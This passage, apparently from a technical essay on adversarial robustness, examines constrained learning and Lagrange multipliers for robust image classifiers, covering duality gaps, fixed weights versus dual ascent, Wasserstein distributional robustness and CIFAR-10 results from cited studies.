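where λ̄ is the larger of two multipliers, one for the training problem and one for the true problem with all blends of networks allowed. A step in their proof drops a term, so the first part should be Mν multiplied by one plus a multiplier, as in the general bound for constrained learning. The bound still shrinks as the network family becomes richer and the sample grows.

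They also prove that some minimiser of the training Lagrangian at the best multiplier has a true standard risk of at most t + ζ. Both results assume exact minimisation, which training a network doesn't guarantee. The third assumption is also demanding for adversarial risk. Robust accuracy often falls sharply between training and test images, although accuracy and loss differ.

### The experiments with adjustable multipliers

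Robey and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Loss limit t | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0% / 1.5% | 93.8% / 16.7% |
| 0.3 | 88.7% / 31.2% | 90.1% / 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% / 48.4% | 86.5% / 42.6% |
| 0.6 | 85.6% / 49.0% | 86.1% / 52.0% |
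| 0.8 | 83.8% / 50.1% | 84.3% / 50.8% |
| 1.1 | 82.1% / 51.7% | 80.4% / 49.9% |

Their own runs of adversarial training and TRADES on ResNet-18 reached 83.8% / 48.1% and 80.7% / 49.6%, so the constrained method did better. But the advantage may not come from adjusting the multiplier. A control experiment with the multiplier fixed at 0.1 reached 86.4% / 49.5%, better on both measures than the adjustable version at t = 0.5 or t = 0.6. They did not try fixed values below 0.1, which might match the more robust networks.

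The control also resembles TRADES. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a KL divergence for the adversarial part and cross-entropy for the standard part. With a fixed multiplier of 0.2, the objective is

KL + 0.2 · cross-entropy = 0.2 · (cross-entropy + 5 · KL),

which is TRADES with a weight of 5 on a smaller overall scale. Yet this version had a standard accuracy of 86.8%, six points above their TRADES network with a weight of 6, and nearly the same robust accuracy. A small change in the weight is unlikely to explain so much. Other training details, such as the size of each update relative to the penalty on large weights, probably matter.

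Small differences in the results also warrant caution, because Robey and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 85.0% for ResNet-18 at t = 0.8 in one table and 83.8% in another.

### Points that no fixed weight can reach

On a convex trade-off curve, every point is optimal for some weight. On a curve that bulges the wrong way, some points are not. Suppose a designer can choose among three classifiers:

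| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% |
| B | 9% | 50% |
| C | 12% | 40% |

With a cap of 50% on robust error, B is the best choice. But a designer who minimises S + λR would never choose B, because it is better than A only when λ is above 0.4 and better than C only when λ is below 0.3.

Dual ascent doesn't automatically solve this. The best multiplier here is 0.35, where A and C tie and B is worse than both. The dual value is 8.5%, which leaves a duality gap of half a point below B's standard error. Choosing A or C by a coin toss for each input would also give a standard error of 8.5%, with a robust error of 50%, even if the adversary saw the result of the toss first. Randomisation can therefore reach the missing part of the curve, but a designer who needs a single fixed classifier can't use it.

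Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the continuous example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, with a multiplier of 0.577. But minimising cos x + λ sin x with a fixed weight λ does not find this solution, because the sum is concave on this interval and its minimum is always at an endpoint. A weight below 1, including the correct multiplier, gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint. A weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary.

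Plain dual ascent fails to converge on this problem too. Ramirez and colleagues damped the multiplier updates, so that λ responds to changes in the violation as well as to its size, and found the right point at every constraint level they tested. Their damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way of adding curvature near the constraint.

Even when a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 step sizes for dual ascent did. At the target, dual ascent was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might find a good weight. The task also involved no adversary. For robust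 training, the experiment supports using constraints to make a chosen level easier to hit, but it gives no reason to expect a better trade-off curve.

### An adversary who moves the whole distribution

A Lipschitz penalty is also exactly equivalent to protection against an adversary stronger than the usual one, which can move each input by at most ε. The stronger adversary can replace the data distribution P₀ with any distribution P within Wasserstein distance ρ, provided it leaves the labels unchanged. It may leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way, as long as the average distance moved is at most ρ.

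Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a duality theorem for this problem. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at x with the label fixed. For continuous losses and distances,

worst average loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + average of [ max over z of ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖ ] }.

The multiplier λ is a charge per unit of distance. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input:

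1. If λ is at least L, moving an input never raises its loss by more than the charge. The adversary leaves every input where it is, and the expression in braces equals λρ plus the ordinary average loss. It is lowest at λ = L.
2. The worst average loss is therefore at most the ordinary average loss plus ρL.
3. Suppose also that inputs can lie anywhere in space and that the loss is convex in the input. In some direction, the loss then keeps rising at a rate that approaches L. If λ is below L, the adversary can gain without limit by moving an input far enough, so no smaller λ helps.

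Under the conditions in step 3, the bound is exact:

worst average loss = average loss + ρL.

The Lipschitz constant of the loss equals the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which damage grows with the adversary's budget. The hinge loss and cross-entropy of a linear score meet the conditions for this equality. For other losses, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the upper bound in step 2 and warns that the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute.

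The clipped ramp with slope 2 shows how much the conditions matter. Its squared loss is not convex in the input, and its inputs lie between −1 and 1. The table gives the increase in average loss for a budget of 0.05.

| Adversary or bound | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Moves every input by at most 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Moves inputs by 0.05 on average | 0.29 |
| Lipschitz bound, ρL | 0.40 |

The distributional adversary uses its entire budget on the 9% of inputs closest to zero and moves them to the far end of the ramp. A designer who uses the Lipschitz penalty to protect against small changes to every image is therefore preparing for a much more damaging attack than those changes.

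Sinha and colleagues make the problem easier by fixing λ and giving up control of ρ. Their penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance the adversary moves the input. If the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most H, and λ is above H, the adversary's objective is strongly concave, so it has a single maximum that gradient steps find quickly. For example, if the loss is x²/2, then H = 1 and the adversary moves x to λx/(λ − 1). This changes the input by 10% at λ = 11 and doubles it at λ = 2. At λ = 1 or below, the problem has no finite solution for most inputs.

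The method therefore works only for weak to moderate attacks. It also needs smooth networks, because finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point, where the objective has zero slope but may not be at its lowest. For a given network, the duality formula gives an upper limit on the average loss at any ρ. This limit is tight when ρ equals the amount of perturbation the adversary actually used. Because it limits the loss, it doesn't directly give a robust error rate.

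### What a positive price in a trained network means

A positive multiplier when optimising over all classifiers is evidence that the data force a trade-off at that level of robustness. Researchers can't observe this multiplier for photographs. They measure one within a single family of classifiers, on one sample, with one optimiser, and any of these can make it positive. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists both conflicts in the data and fragile features that networks learn as explanations of the trade-off.

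In Nakkiran's first task, a linear classifier that adds up fewer features is more robust but less accurate. Once the designer allows rounding, robustness no longer reduces accuracy, even though the data haven't changed.

A change in training that trades robust accuracy for standard accuracy in one network can improve both in another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by randomly chosen amounts and doubled the sampling weight of unaltered images. In a ResNet-18, the doubling raised standard accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. In a WideResNet-28-10, it raised standard accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.27% to 46.63%. The ResNet-18 trained without the doubling can't have been on the trade-off curve for its design, because the one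 trained with it was better on both measures.

The sample affects the price as well, as the gains of WideResNet-70-16 from extra images showed.

Robey and colleagues' ResNet-50 results show a problem with the optimiser or the loss. Relaxing the limit from 0.6 to 1.1 lowered standard accuracy by 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 2.1. A looser limit still permits every network that meets the stricter one, so an exact solver could not produce a higher adversarial risk. One possibility is that training missed a better network that was still available, in which case the measured multiplier depends on the optimiser. The other is that adversarial risk fell while robust mistakes became more common, in which case the multiplier measures a trade-off in loss that doesn't carry over to accuracy.
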